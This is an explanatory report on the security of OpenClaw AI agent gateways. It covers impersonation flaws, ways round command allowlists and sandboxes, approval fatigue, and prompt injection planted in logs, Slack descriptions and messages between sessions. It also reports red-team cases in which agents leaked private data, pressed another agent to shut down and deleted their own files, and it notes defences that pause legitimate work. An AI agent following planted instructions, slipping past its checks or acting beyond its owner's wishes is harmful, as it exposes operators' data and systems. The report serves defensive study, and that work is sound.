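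Aaron Costello of the security firm AppOmni found serious flaws in both steps in the connections ServiceNow had added for AI agents. According to AppOmni's *Agentic AI security vulnerability*, every customer's system came with the same secret, and linking an account required only an email address. Anyone who had the secret and knew an administrator's email address could therefore act as that administrator. Multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof such as a code from a phone, did not prevent this because this route did not require it.

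An email address is more stable than a Telegram username, so ServiceNow's problem differed from the one in OpenClaw's adapters. The address was a reasonable way to identify an account, but ServiceNow had no good evidence that the sender owned that account. Colleagues, customers and anyone who has an administrator's business card may know the administrator's address.

ServiceNow confirmed in CVE Program's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026) that someone without a login could impersonate another user and do whatever that user was allowed to do. It rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 and credited Costello with finding it. The entry doesn't explain the cause, so the details about the shared secret and the email address come from AppOmni.

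Costello considered the impersonation fairly low-risk on its own. The older chatbot followed fixed workflows, and an impostor could not see the replies, so the worst he described was a misleading message to support staff. The risk grew once the impostor could also reach AI agents. ServiceNow supplied customers with an agent that could create records in any table, including those that held user accounts and their roles. In Costello's demonstration, the agent created a new account with administrator rights.

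That agent asked for confirmation but accepted the answer through the same impersonated conversation, so the impostor could approve their own request. The Bitbucket app that Chen and colleagues tested in 2022 had a similar weakness. A confirmation request protects against impersonation only if it reaches the real person through a channel the impostor doesn't control.

AppOmni reported the flaw on 23 October 2025, and ServiceNow replaced the secret and removed the powerful agent a week later. The Hacker News (2026) reports that ServiceNow updated most of the systems it hosts and gave patches to customers who run their own. There was no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw before it became public in January.

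AppOmni warns that the same weakness could remain in connections customers have built themselves, and that someone could steal even a well-chosen secret. It recommends requiring multi-factor authentication when linking an account, which means changing the setting and also making the script that links accounts carry out the extra check. The advice on account linking is sound, but AppOmni sells protection for ServiceNow and offers no comparison to support its claim that this is the most severe AI-driven vulnerability found so far.

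Stronger proof at that point would still not let ServiceNow verify who is using the linked chat account six months later. Dana's gateway has the same limitation. A thief who takes over her Telegram account will pass the sender check until someone removes the account from the allowlist. The thief will also receive any approval request OpenClaw sends to her Telegram chat.

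## February to May 2026: approving and confining commands

Dana never changed OpenClaw's default command policy, so web-1 runs whatever the agent requests. She could set OpenClaw to ask her about unfamiliar commands, or put the agent in a sandbox so that a bad command does less damage. Between February and May 2026, researchers published serious flaws in both safeguards.

### How OpenClaw decides whether to run a command

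OpenClaw's documentation from November describes five modes for commands that run outside a sandbox:

| Mode | What OpenClaw does with a command |
|---|---|
| `deny` | Refuses it |
| `allowlist` | Runs it if it matches a stored list, and otherwise refuses without asking |
| `ask` | Runs it if it matches the list, and otherwise asks a person |
| `auto` | Runs it if it matches the list, and otherwise sends it to an automatic reviewer, which can allow it once, refuse it or pass it to a person |
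| `full` | Runs it without asking |

The machine that would run the command also has its own policy. If web-1's policy is stricter than the gateway's, web-1's normally applies.

Suppose Dana chooses `ask`, and the agent tries to delete an old log. OpenClaw first analyses the command's text, splitting it if it contains several commands and identifying the program each part would start. It then looks for each program on the agent's command allowlist, which is separate from the sender allowlist. An entry can give a program's name or its exact location on the disk, and can also restrict the arguments, the words after the program's name that tell it what to act on. Every part of the line has to match an entry.

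If any part doesn't match, the gateway asks Dana. OpenClaw stores the exact command and its working folder with the approval request, and web-1 later runs that stored version, so nobody can get her approval for one command and then swap in another. According to OpenClaw's *Exec approvals — advanced*, a request expires after 30 minutes by default, and OpenClaw then refuses the command. By default, it also refuses if it has no way to reach anyone for approval.

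Dana can allow the command once, refuse it or choose "always allow". In February, "always allow" saved the program's location, as Suwansathit and colleagues describe. If Dana had chosen it when the agent asked to delete one old log, the agent could later have used the same program to delete other files without asking. By November, the saved permission applied only when the program ran with the same arguments in the same folder. Older saved permissions that aren't tied to a folder stop working when an operator upgrades to version 2026.8.1 or later.

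Permissions for scheduled tasks are narrower still. Each applies to one task and only to a command that matches byte for byte, so even small changes bring back the approval prompts. If the agent deletes each log by name and the names contain the date, Dana has to approve a new command every day.

### When the shell reads a command differently

Analysing a command's text is the hardest part, because the text doesn't reliably show what the command will do. Suwansathit and colleagues examined three flaws in the code that compared commands with the allowlist. The maintainers fixed all three between 22 and 24 February.

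One flaw arose because OpenClaw and the shell handled line breaks inside quotation marks differently. A line could therefore contain a second command that OpenClaw treated as ordinary text. OpenClaw approved the line, and the shell ran both commands.

Another involved BusyBox, a single program file that contains many small tools, including a shell. OpenClaw recognised several programs that start other programs. When an operator chose "always allow" for one of those, OpenClaw saved the approval for the program being started. It did not recognise BusyBox, so it saved the approval for BusyBox itself. Permanently approving one harmless command run through BusyBox's shell therefore approved every other command the agent might run that way.

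The third flaw was in how OpenClaw handled simple text tools such as `sort`, which puts lines in order. OpenClaw let the agent use these tools freely but banned certain options, because even `sort` has an option that starts another program. Many Unix tools accept shortened option names, but OpenClaw's list of banned options contained only the full names, so it did not block the shortened ones.

A similar flaw became public in May. *Claw Chain* (2026), by the security firm Cyera, describes commands that appeared safe when OpenClaw checked them but could reveal secrets when the shell ran them, because the shell replaced the names of environment variables with their values. These variables are settings that a program inherits when it starts, and they often include passwords and access keys. Cyera rated the flaw 8.8 out of 10.

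OSV records a flaw in OpenClaw's Mac software that affected operators who listed trusted programs by name alone. A different program with the same name could run without approval. OpenClaw now matches a bare name only when the system finds the program through its usual search path, but listing a program's exact location is still safer.

Even a perfect reading of a command's text would leave a large gap. If Dana allows Python, a programming language, the agent can write a program that does almost anything and run it with the approved command. OpenClaw has a setting, off by default, that requires extra approval for code written directly into the command line, but it doesn't examine what a program saved in a file will do.

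### Refusing what the policy cannot interpret

Since the February repairs, OpenClaw has treated a line with the ambiguous line break as one it cannot analyse, so the allowlist can't approve it. The maintainers also wrote a module that looks for the program BusyBox would run and saves no permission if it cannot identify one. OpenClaw now expands shortened options before checking them and rejects any that are unknown or could mean two things.

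A security check should err toward refusing commands it can't interpret, for the same reason that an allowlist protected the gateway's settings better than a denylist in April. If a refused command is harmless, the operator sees the refusal and can complain.

Suwansathit and colleagues recommend checking how the shell will interpret a command or, alternatively, starting approved programs directly, without a shell. The second approach would have prevented the line-break flaw, but not the other two, because BusyBox and `sort` interpret their own arguments. Checking a command's meaning fully would require knowing how every shell and every approved program behaves, so OpenClaw would still need to refuse some commands.

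In allowlist mode, OpenClaw does not support redirection, which sends a command's output to a file. By default, only six text tools run without an allowlist entry. The maintainers permanently exclude three other popular tools (`awk`, `sed` and `jq`) from this group because they can't check what those tools will do. If a command would run a script and OpenClaw can't identify exactly one file to check, it won't run the command through the approval process.

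Such commands are common in software projects, and the maintainers suggest either running them in a sandbox or setting a policy to trust them outright. An operator who keeps running into refusals may choose to trust them, because changing the mode to `full` takes less work than building a sandbox.

### What a person can judge from a phone

Since January, OpenClaw has been able to send approval requests as Discord direct messages with three buttons. It can now also send them through other channels and to its own phone apps. Users can respond from an Apple Watch paired with an iPhone, either allowing a command once or denying it.

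A phone works well enough for some decisions. Dana can tell whether she expected the agent to do anything just then. She may also notice that a command names the backup folder, or that it would run on web-1 when she asked about her office machine.

If the command runs a script, the request doesn't include the script's contents. If it deletes a folder called `old-data`, Dana can't tell from the name whether the folder contains the only copy of last year's orders. She also can't see why the model chose the command. It could have been following an instruction planted in a log. At her desk she could open the script or list the folder before answering, but on a phone she has to guess, refuse or wait until she can check.

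OpenClaw tries to record a script's contents when it prepares the approval request, and it refuses to run the script if someone changes it while Dana decides. The maintainers call this protection "best-effort". For some commands inside a shell line on a remote node, OpenClaw does not detect when someone replaces a program before Dana approves the request.

On Slack, Microsoft Teams and Matrix, a task's commands can by default be approved from the chat that started it, so an impostor who gets past the sender check could also approve them. On Telegram, Discord and QQ, the approver must be on a separate list. The maintainers advise treating permission to approve commands as equivalent to permission to run them.

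### How often people catch a dangerous command

Approval requests also become less effective when people see too many of them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve. As an alternative, auto mode uses a classifier, which automatically sorts actions into categories, to decide whether Claude Code may act.

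When Anthropic made auto mode the default for most subscribers in August 2026, it reported in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that users approved 97% of prompts. The high approval rate alone is weak evidence of fatigue, because most of the commands were probably safe and people were right to approve them.

A controlled study gives better evidence. Anthropic recruited 1,053 paid developers without telling them which behaviour it was testing, according to the chart caption that Willison quotes. The website Hyrax reports that the developers stopped a dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 cases (13.6%). Their block rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), and its rate did not fall during sessions.

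The decline from 17% to 5% is consistent with approval fatigue. But people missed about five out of six dangerous commands even near the start, so fatigue explains only part of the problem. Many participants may not have recognised the danger or never read the prompts closely. They may also have taken less care in a paid test than with their own servers. Anthropic ran the study on a product it sells, so an independent repeat would be valuable.

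Nobody appears to have measured this for chat gateways. Dana would probably see fewer prompts than a programmer who uses Claude Code all day, which should help. But her phone would show her less information, and she may know less about shell commands than the developers in the study.

One way to reduce fatigue is to send people fewer questions. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes a prototype at Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, in which a small AI model approved the routine 90% of actions and sent sensitive ones to a person through Slack. OpenClaw's `auto` mode works similarly. The model may approve an action it should have sent to a person, and Willison points out that Anthropic's classifier still let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

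People may also judge whole plans better than single commands. Hyrax reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans and 3% of permission prompts. The difference may only mean that plans need changes more often. Approving a plan is also a weaker safeguard if the agent doesn't follow it, as Auto-GPT's users found in 2023.

### What a container can reach

A sandbox limits the damage from a bad command even if nobody notices the command. OpenClaw leaves sandboxing off by default. If Dana turns it on, the usual choice is a Docker container, which gives programs their own view of the machine's files and network.

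By default, the container has its own working folder and no network access. Dana can give it read-only or read-write access to the agent's main workspace. She can also make other folders available inside the container by mounting them. Each added folder makes the agent more useful but gives a hostile program more to read or damage.

Mounting Docker's control socket, a special file through which programs send commands to Docker, is much more dangerous. A program in a container that can use the socket can have Docker start another container with access to the host's whole disk, so the sandbox provides almost no protection.

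Suwansathit and colleagues found that OpenClaw's early sandbox code passed container settings to Docker without checking them. An ordinary sandbox was still reasonably isolated, because Docker isolates containers by default. But a malicious plugin, an altered settings file or a misled agent that could write to the settings might give the container access to Docker's control socket or connect it to the host machine's network. The developers had assumed that only a trusted operator would supply the settings.

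Before the repair, OpenClaw's documentation advised only that users mount the control socket read-only unless the container needed more access. This was weak advice because a read-only mount stops a program from replacing the socket file but not from sending commands through it.

In February the maintainers added a check that runs before a container starts. It blocks mounts of the control socket and several system folders, including those that contain system settings and the administrator's files. It also blocks mounts of any parent folder that would expose them, and it can follow links to find the folder a path actually leads to. By June, OpenClaw's documentation told operators not to mount the host's control socket in agent sandboxes.

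The check blocks only the forbidden places its developers listed. The version that Suwansathit and colleagues reproduce omits ordinary users' home folders, where people often keep their server login keys. OpenClaw's later documentation advises mounting such secrets read-only, but a program can still copy read-only files. The researchers also want OpenClaw to refuse settings that share the machine's network or switch off certain Linux protections.

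Of the 39 sandbox advisories in the full set, two were critical and 14 were high-severity. One described a remote desktop for viewing the sandbox that required no login, so anyone who could reach it over the network could control what was running inside.

### The gap between checking a file and using it

Some of the flaws in Cyera's May report affected OpenShell, another sandbox that operators can use with OpenClaw. Programs inside it were supposed to reach only certain folders. OpenClaw checked that a requested file was in one of them and then opened the file.

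Between those two steps, another program could replace the file with a symbolic link, which redirects any program that opens it to another location. OpenClaw had checked the harmless original, but it then opened whatever the link pointed to, which could be a password file outside the sandbox. Engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw.

Cyera found the mistake in the code for reading files and the code for writing them. It rated the reading flaw (CVE-2026-44113) 7.7 and the writing flaw (CVE-2026-44112) 9.6. The writing flaw was worse because an attacker could use it to change OpenClaw's settings or leave a program on the machine for later use.

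The remaining flaw, CVE-2026-44118, let a program that ran on the gateway's machine and had a valid token gain the owner's powers. OpenClaw accepted the program's claim to be acting for the owner without checking it against the login session. Clients had also been able to claim permissions for themselves in March.

Cyera describes how an attacker could combine the four. A malicious plugin or a prompt injection would first get a program running in the sandbox. The program could then collect secrets, obtain the owner's powers and make changes that lasted after the original task ended.

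The consequences could be severe, but the attack has to start inside the sandbox, and the two file flaws affected only operators who used OpenShell. Many gateways had no sandbox, so a hostile program on those would not have needed to escape one. eSecurity Planet's *OpenClaw Vulnerabilities Could Enable Full AI Agent Takeover* notes that Cyera did not report anyone using the flaws in real attacks. The maintainers had fixed all four flaws before Cyera published. The Next Web's *Four OpenClaw flaws let attackers steal data, escalate privileges, and plant backdoors* lists the fixed version as 2026.4.22.

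Programmers usually avoid this kind of flaw by opening the file once, checking the opened file and then working only with it. Checking the path twice would shorten the gap between the check and the use but not close it. OpenClaw's approval process has a similar gap, but it can last half an hour rather than a fraction of a second.

A guide from the University of Cambridge describes a stronger sandbox for coding agents that uses very small virtual machines. Each has its own kernel, the core of the operating system, and its own copy of Docker. A container shares the main machine's kernel, so a flaw in that kernel can affect everything on the machine. But a virtual machine can't protect a folder that the user shares with it.

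### Judging a request or limiting its consequences

Approval and sandboxing protect Dana in different ways. When she approves a command, she can judge that particular request using what she knows. She might know, for example, that the March logs matter because of a dispute with a customer. Approval fails if she is careless or if the request doesn't show her what she needs to know.

A sandbox works the same way whether or not Dana is paying attention. If the backup folder isn't available inside it, the agent can't delete the backups by mistake, and an attacker who controls the agent can't delete them either. But a sandbox doesn't limit the agent to the actions Dana wants. If she gives the agent access to the log folder to free some space, it can also delete the March logs.

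Dana's original request also shows why operators leave sandboxes off. An agent confined to an isolated container on her office machine can't clean up the disk on web-1, so she has to decide how much access to that server to give it. She could use both safeguards by limiting the agent to the log folder and having it ask her before each deletion. She would still be relying on her own judgement for the logs, but a mistake could not delete the backups.

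### What stronger enforcement costs

*ClawKeeper* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds several protections to OpenClaw. It puts safety rules in the model's prompt, installs a plugin that checks for attacks and weak settings, and runs a "watcher", a second OpenClaw agent that follows the first agent's conversation and tool calls. The watcher can stop a task or pause it until the user confirms.

The team tested ClawKeeper against 140 attacks, with 20 in each of seven categories such as prompt injection, destructive commands and malicious skills. Human reviewers counted a defence as successful if it blocked the threat without harming legitimate functions. ClawKeeper succeeded against 85% to 90% of the attacks in each category, and 123 overall. The best competing tool in each category succeeded against 45% to 70%.

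These are good results, but the team wrote both the attacks and the defence, and each category has only 20 cases, so a single case changes the category's score by five percentage points. The other 17 attacks succeeded, and a real attacker who fails can usually try again.

The study has no separate test with ordinary tasks, so it doesn't measure how often ClawKeeper interrupts harmless work. Its examples suggest this could happen regularly. In one, a user requested a multi-step software deployment, and the watcher paused it because the agent had made too many tool calls in one turn. In another, the agent withheld passwords from a file the user had asked to see. That protects the passwords from a stranger but could annoy their owner. Each pause also gives the user another prompt to answer, with the same risk of approval fatigue.

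Running the watcher on the same machine takes roughly as much computing power as a second copy of OpenClaw. An operator can host it elsewhere, but then has to send the agent's conversations to another server.

Liu and colleagues argue that an attacker who misleads the first agent can't switch off the watcher, because the watcher runs separately. This is an advantage over safety rules in a prompt, which an attacker can tell the model to ignore. However, the watcher gets its information from plugins inside the first agent. If an attacker could disable those plugins, the watcher might have nothing to examine.

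*Docker Sandbox*, the documentation for one developer's OpenClaw gateway, describes a simpler approach with two containers. Most commands run in a container without a network connection, so a hostile program there cannot directly send files to an outsider. Commands that start with an approved name, such as GitHub's `gh`, run in another container that has internet access and a GitHub token.

The operator has to know in advance which tools need the internet, because any tool missing from the list will fail when it tries to connect. OpenClaw's standard container also does not include Node, which many skills need, so the operator has to either build a custom container image or install Node when the container starts. Installing it at startup requires allowing internet access, changes to the container's system files and administrator rights inside it. Operators who choose OpenShell instead give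 up the sandboxed browser and the ability to mount extra folders.

The gateway with two containers still uses a command's text to decide where to run it, so it could send a command to the wrong container. The command would then have internet access and a GitHub token, but it would still be inside a container. On web-1, a command that gets past the policy runs with all the permissions of the node program.

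## February 2026 onward: instructions hidden in messages, logs and shared sessions

A sender allowlist controls who can give Dana's agent a task, but not what the agent reads while carrying it out, and any of that text can influence the model's next tool call.

*A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter in KimiClaw, a Moonshot AI service built on OpenClaw. KimiClaw's web page refuses to send a user's message if it contains certain sensitive terms, such as the location of a well-known system file. Because the filter sits between the user and the gateway, it does not stop the same terms from reaching the model when the agent opens a document that contains them.

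Suwansathit and colleagues found four cases in OpenClaw's February advisories where the software itself inserted outside text into the prompt. The developers had treated a channel description or folder name as information, without considering that someone might write one to look like an instruction.

### Slack descriptions, logs and folder names

Slack members can often edit a channel's topic and description. Up to version 2026.2.2, OpenClaw could copy both into the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the conversation. Developers train models to give these instructions more weight than ordinary text. A workspace member who was not on the sender allowlist could therefore add to the agent's instructions without sending it a message.

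GitHub's *GHSA-782P-5FR5-7FJ8* (2026) calls this flaw "Remote Code Execution" in its title, while Tenable's *CVE-2026-24764* rates it low. GitHub's title describes the worst case, in which the model follows the planted text and has a tool that can run commands. On a gateway with Dana's settings, the worst case would be as serious as the title suggests. Version 2026.2.3 fixed the flaw.

The security firm Eye Security found a similar problem in the gateway's own logs. *Log Poisoning in OpenClaw* (2026) describes how the firm's researchers installed OpenClaw on a spare Mac Mini, made some mistakes in the setup, and asked the agent for help. The agent read its logs to find the cause. The researchers then noticed thousands of warnings there, some containing text that outside programs had supplied.

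When a program disconnected before logging in, the gateway logged two headers from its request, one naming the website the request came from and one naming the software. The program could write anything in these headers, and the gateway accepted nearly 14,800 characters of unsanitized text. So anyone who could reach the gateway could leave several pages of text in the log without a password. The text would have no effect until somebody asked the agent to troubleshoot and it read the log.

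In Eye Security's tests, the agent read the planted text, warned of a possible prompt injection and took no harmful action. The researchers could not reliably get it to obey, but they tried a limited set of texts on their own installation and thought a determined attacker with that much space might do better. GitLab's *GHSA-g27f-9qjv-22pm* (2026) lists every version before 2026.2.13 as affected.

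The repair covers only the gateway's log. Dana's gateway was fairly safe from this flaw because it listens only on its own machine. But web-1 is a public web server, so its logs record text from every visitor, and OpenClaw's maintainers can't clean those logs for her. Eye Security also recommends designing agents not to read raw logs that contain untrusted text, but that would rule out much of the troubleshooting people want agents to do.

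Suwansathit and colleagues cite a different log advisory, about headers from Sentry, an error-tracking service, which suggests that developers made this mistake more than once. In another of their four cases, OpenClaw includes the file path of the agent's workspace in the prompt, and a folder name can be long enough to contain a sentence. If Dana unpacked a supplier's files and had the agent work inside them, the supplier could have written part of her agent's prompt. In the last case, OpenClaw presented the names of linked resources to the model as the agent's memory.

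Cleaning and shortening these fields makes an attack harder but cannot solve the general problem, because a short, clean log entry can still contain an instruction, and an agent that never reads outside text can't do much.

### Messages that one session sends to another

OpenClaw agents can also send messages to each other's sessions. Suppose Dana adds a second agent that answers customers' questions and passes delivery problems to her main agent. The main agent's model then reads the second agent's messages, which may contain text that a customer wrote.

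Language model APIs usually require each entry in a conversation to have a role, such as "user" for what the person wrote or "assistant" for the model's replies. OpenClaw stored messages from other sessions under "user", and up to version 2026.2.12 it recorded nothing else to distinguish them from Dana's own. A customer could have misled the second agent into sending an instruction that the main agent's model would treat as Dana's. GitHub's *GHSA-W5C7-9QQW-6645* (2026) compares this to a confused deputy, a program that someone else tricks into misusing its authority.

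Version 2026.2.13 added a field to each message that identifies its source as an outside user, another session or the system itself. When the gateway rebuilds a conversation for the model, it also puts the words "Inter-session message" in front of any message that came from another session. These messages still have the role "user", because a new role might not work with every model provider. For operators who could not update, PT Security's *PT-2026-22455* recommends restricting the tool that sends these messages and not treating the role alone as proof of authority.

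Ordinary code can use the field to enforce a rule without relying on the model's judgement. For example, the code that prepares the agent's long-term memory now skips messages from other sessions, so a misleading message is less likely to reappear weeks later attributed to Dana.

The label in front of the message is only a hint to the model, which may still do what the message asks. The model can't ignore every labelled message, because agents also send each other legitimate work. The label also identifies only the last sender. If the second agent passes on a customer's hostile request, "Inter-session message" is accurate but doesn't show that the request came from a customer.

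Outsiders can't forge the field because the gateway fills it in itself when it passes a message along. Suwansathit and colleagues attribute this protection to OpenClaw accepting only three values, but that check alone would not be enough, since a forger could choose one of the three.

By default, according to OpenClaw's maintainers, an agent outside a sandbox can message every agent's sessions on the gateway, while a sandboxed agent can reach only the sessions it started. Dana could limit which agents may contact each other or turn off messaging between them. Running the customer agent in a sandbox would also help, although her main agent could still read that agent's conversations, including anything hostile in them.

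### A way out for the data

To steal data, an attacker also needs the agent to send it somewhere they can read it. A visitor who plants text in web-1's logs will not see the agent's ordinary replies, which go to Dana on Telegram. But if the agent can also send email or post in other channels, the visitor can plant instructions to send the data to an address or channel they have access to.

An agent can send out a password or a customer list through a messaging tool, but operators may leave the tool on because it appears less dangerous than a shell. Disconnecting the sandbox from the network does not prevent this if the agent can still send messages through the gateway, and neither do command policies that examine only shell commands. A fixed list of permitted recipients would help, because an attacker would then have to be on the list or have access to an account on it.

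Leaks of this kind don't always need hidden instructions. In an experiment in *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), an agent called Jarvis managed the mailbox of an invented owner. The researchers had put a Social Security number and bank details in the emails. Jarvis refused a direct request for the number. But when a researcher who was not the owner mentioned an urgent deadline and asked for the recent emails and their contents, Jarvis posted the details in full on Discord. It could do this because it had access to both the private mailbox and the stranger's chat.

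### Two weeks of attacks on six agents

The leak was one of eleven failures that Shapira and colleagues reported in February 2026. They ran six OpenClaw agents on separate virtual machines, four using Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and two using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agents had Discord access, email accounts, lasting memory and an unrestricted shell, in some cases with administrator rights. They could also edit the files that contained their own instructions. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers tried to make the agents misbehave.

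In the most relevant case, a researcher suggested to Ash, one of the Kimi agents, that they write a "constitution" for the Discord server together. They kept it in an online document that the researcher could edit, and Ash saved the link in its memory file. The researcher later added "holidays" on which agents should behave in particular ways, including a security test day when Ash was supposed to get other agents to shut down.

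The researcher then asked Ash what day it was and told it to check the constitution. Ash followed the new rules and sent another agent a manipulative email intended to make that agent shut down. Ash also removed people from the server after the researcher added them to a list of banned members and asked it to enforce the bans. Without being asked, Ash sent the link to another agent, which gave the researcher a possible way to influence that agent too.

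The constitution was harmless when Ash accepted it, and the harmful text appeared in it afterwards. OpenShell's file flaws had a similar cause, since OpenClaw checked one file and then opened another. Saving a copy of the constitution would have kept out the later changes, but the researcher could still have persuaded Ash to accept a harmful rule at the start.

Another researcher tried more conventional injections: encoded instructions, instructions in an image, false configuration commands and fake administrator tags. The agent refused all of them, including more than 14 variations on the fake tags. It decoded the hidden text and correctly described its purpose. One plausible explanation is that the models had learned to recognise common forms of prompt injection, but an agreed set of house rules did not look like one.

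The agents also checked identity inconsistently. When a researcher changed his Discord display name to match the owner's, Ash compared the permanent account numbers and refused his orders. He then opened a new private channel under the same false name. Ash, which had no record of the earlier attempt there, accepted him as the owner and deleted its own memory and instruction files. Here the model itself decided who the owner was, whereas the channel adapters' flaws had been in fixed code.

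Shapira and colleagues set out to show that certain failures can happen, which takes only one clear example. They did not try to estimate how often attacks succeed. They also gave hostile strangers access to agents with very broad powers, an arrangement that OpenClaw's maintainers explicitly do not support. Their results are of little use for assessing an agent that only its owner can message, but more useful for agents in shared chat rooms, where operators may not know everyone.

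### Scripted attacks and what the percentages measure

Two other teams ran fixed sets of attacks and published the results as percentages. *Don't Let the Claw Grip Your Hand* (Shan, Xin and colleagues, March 2026) describes tests of OpenClaw with six models against 47 attacks, each lasting up to three conversational turns. The team ran the attacks first on unmodified OpenClaw, then with an added layer that checked tool calls for dangerous patterns and could block the calls or require a person's approval.

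| Model | Attacks stopped without the added layer | Attacks stopped with it | Response to instructions hidden in a file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.0% | 91.5% | Refused |
| Qwen3 Max | 68.1% | 72.3% | Refused |
| GPT 5.3 Codex | 48.9% | 65.9% | Varied between the two runs |
| Kimi K2.5 | 27.7% | 31.9% | Followed them |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.4% | 25.5% | Followed them |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 17.0% | 19.1% | Followed them |

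Only the last column covers prompt injection, and it comes from a single scenario. The team asked the agent to summarise a file containing instructions to send the machine's environment variables to an outside server. The models differed strikingly, but one scenario can't establish a rate, so the table doesn't show that injection succeeds 17% of the time against Claude or 83% of the time against DeepSeek.

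The percentages also cover many other things that Shan and colleagues counted as attacks, including direct requests to read a system log outside the agent's workspace. Dana might reasonably make that request herself, and OpenClaw's default settings allow it. A low score therefore partly reflects a model doing what its user asked. A model that refused every request would have scored 100%, and the team left the trade-off between security and usefulness to later work.

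The added layer stopped between one and eight more attacks, depending on the model. The team also left for later work any trials in which real people approve commands. In Anthropic's study of Claude Code, people stopped fewer than one in seven dangerous commands, so an attack may still succeed even when a person must approve the command.

In April, Wang and colleagues published the results of running 205 tests in 13 categories on OpenClaw and five related products. The categories follow the stages of a break-in, such as gathering information about a network, stealing credentials and spreading to other machines. No category measures prompt injection separately.

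Attacks that gathered information worked best, with an average success rate above 65%. Agents have trouble refusing them because normal administration uses the same commands. For example, Dana's agent begins by examining web-1 when she asks about its disk.

With Kimi K2.5 as the model, attacks that tried to spread to other machines succeeded 8.33% of the time on OpenClaw and 66.67% on KimiClaw. Those figures would fit one and eight successes out of twelve tests, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the gap is large. Results also varied by model, with attempts to send data out of OpenClaw succeeding 20% of the time with Kimi K2.5 and never with GPT-5.4-Mini.

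These experiments tested models from early 2026 or before. For some newer models, developers publish injection rates in system cards, the technical reports that accompany a model's release. These rates can help an operator compare versions of a model, but they are not directly comparable to the percentages above, which mostly measure other things. The difference between OpenClaw and KimiClaw also suggests that a rate from a developer's own test setup may not apply to a gateway with different tools.

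### Is a misled model a vulnerability?

In the September version of their trust model, OpenClaw's maintainers say they close reports of prompt injection unless the attack also gets past a policy, a login or a sandbox. Suwansathit and colleagues do not discuss this rule, but they argue that a misled model can do damage through tool calls that look legitimate, because the command policy checks the request but not the model's reason for making it.

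For example, a visitor to Dana's shop plants an instruction in web-1's logs to copy the customer database to an outside server. The agent reads the instruction while investigating why the disk is full and runs the copy command.

Under the maintainers' rule, this is not a vulnerability in OpenClaw, because Dana's account was genuine, the default policy allowed the command, and there was no sandbox to escape. Every check worked as its developers intended. Suwansathit and colleagues would point out that the customer database is still gone and that nothing in OpenClaw could have detected the problem.

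Both accounts are correct. The maintainers are deciding which reports need a change to OpenClaw's code. No change they could make would guarantee that a model never follows an instruction in a log, so there would be no fixed version to list in an advisory about the general problem. Suwansathit and colleagues describe the risk to someone who runs the software, which is the same with or without an advisory.

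Under this rule, the maintainers would have a vulnerability to fix if Dana had set OpenClaw to ask about unfamiliar commands and the copying command had run anyway. With the default settings, the same log text causes the same theft, but it doesn't count as a vulnerability because there is no approval check to bypass. The maintainers chose those defaults, yet they advise operators to "assume the model can be manipulated" and to limit the damage it could do, which is hard to reconcile with running every command without asking.

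A policy that denies a tool will deny it even when the model has been misled. Suwansathit and colleagues therefore overstate their case when they write that a misled model may call a tool the policy would otherwise have denied, making the policy irrelevant. Their argument does work for tools the policy permits, which on a gateway like Dana's include the shell.

A malicious skill was published under the name "yahoofinance" in OpenClaw's public registry. Its instructions listed an extra program as a requirement, but the program was malware. The agent would pass this on to its user as an ordinary installation step, and the user would run the program themselves. The attack could succeed without any tool calls by the agent, so even a strict command policy would have had nothing to check.

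The maintainers have been more flexible than their rule suggests. In February they fixed flaws involving Slack descriptions, the gateway's logs and messages between sessions, although none of these flaws by itself got past a policy or a sandbox. In each case, OpenClaw's own code had put outside text somewhere that made it look more trustworthy or made it easier to plant. That is a sensible criterion for deciding what to fix, because developers can change where their code puts outside text.

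### Marking untrusted text

Suwansathit and colleagues propose extending origin labels to everything in the prompt, including channel descriptions, skills and tool output. The gateway would then check where an instruction came from before allowing a tool call. For example, it could allow a deletion that Dana requested but block one prompted by a line in a log.

The labels would be fairly easy to add. Connecting them to a tool call is harder, because the model reads the whole prompt at once and its output does not reliably show which sentence led to its decision. If the agent deletes a folder after reading both Dana's request and a log, the gateway can't determine which of them led to the deletion. The model's own explanation is not good evidence, because the model may have been misled.

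Shapira and colleagues go further and call prompt injection "a structural feature" of these systems, because a model receives instructions and data in the same stream of text. That is a good reason not to expect labels to stop every attack, but they may help a model resist some, and fixed code can act on them. For instance, the gateway could restrict the agent's tools whenever text from an outsider has entered the session.

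### Choosing a more resistant model

Changing the model is probably an operator's easiest defence, since it may require changing only one setting. Results from Shan and colleagues suggest that it can make a real difference. Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3 Max refused the hidden instructions that three other models followed, even though the rest of the software was the same.

A low injection success rate is less reassuring when an attacker can easily try many times. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a 1% success rate and 100 attempts, that is about 63%. Real attempts are not fully independent, because a model that refuses one text will often refuse similar ones. But a visitor can add lines to a web server's log all day with almost no effort, and can change the wording each time.

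Resistance to known attacks may also not extend to unfamiliar ones. The agents in *Agents of Chaos* refused instructions disguised as system messages, yet Ash followed instructions in a document it had helped to write. An operator who relies only on the model may have no protection against attacks unlike those its developers trained it to refuse.

### Taking away tools around untrusted text

The most dependable defence is to limit the harm an agent can do when it reads untrusted text. The visitor can steal the customer database only if the agent reads the visitor's instruction, has access to the database and can send the data out. Removing any one of these conditions prevents that theft, even if the model is completely misled.

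This conflicts with what people want from an agent. OpenClaw, like Auto-GPT, depends on letting the output of one command influence the next. If the gateway removed the shell as soon as the agent opened a log, the agent could find out what was filling web-1's disk but not fix the problem.

Dana could avoid some of the conflict by dividing the job. To find the largest folders, the agent needs their names and sizes but not the contents of the logs. Names can contain instructions too, as OpenClaw's file-path advisory showed, but they give an attacker less room to write them. If the contents are needed, a separate agent with no shell and no messaging tool could read them and write Dana a summary. She would have to read the summary herself instead of passing it straight to the main agent, because it could still contain the visitor's instruction.

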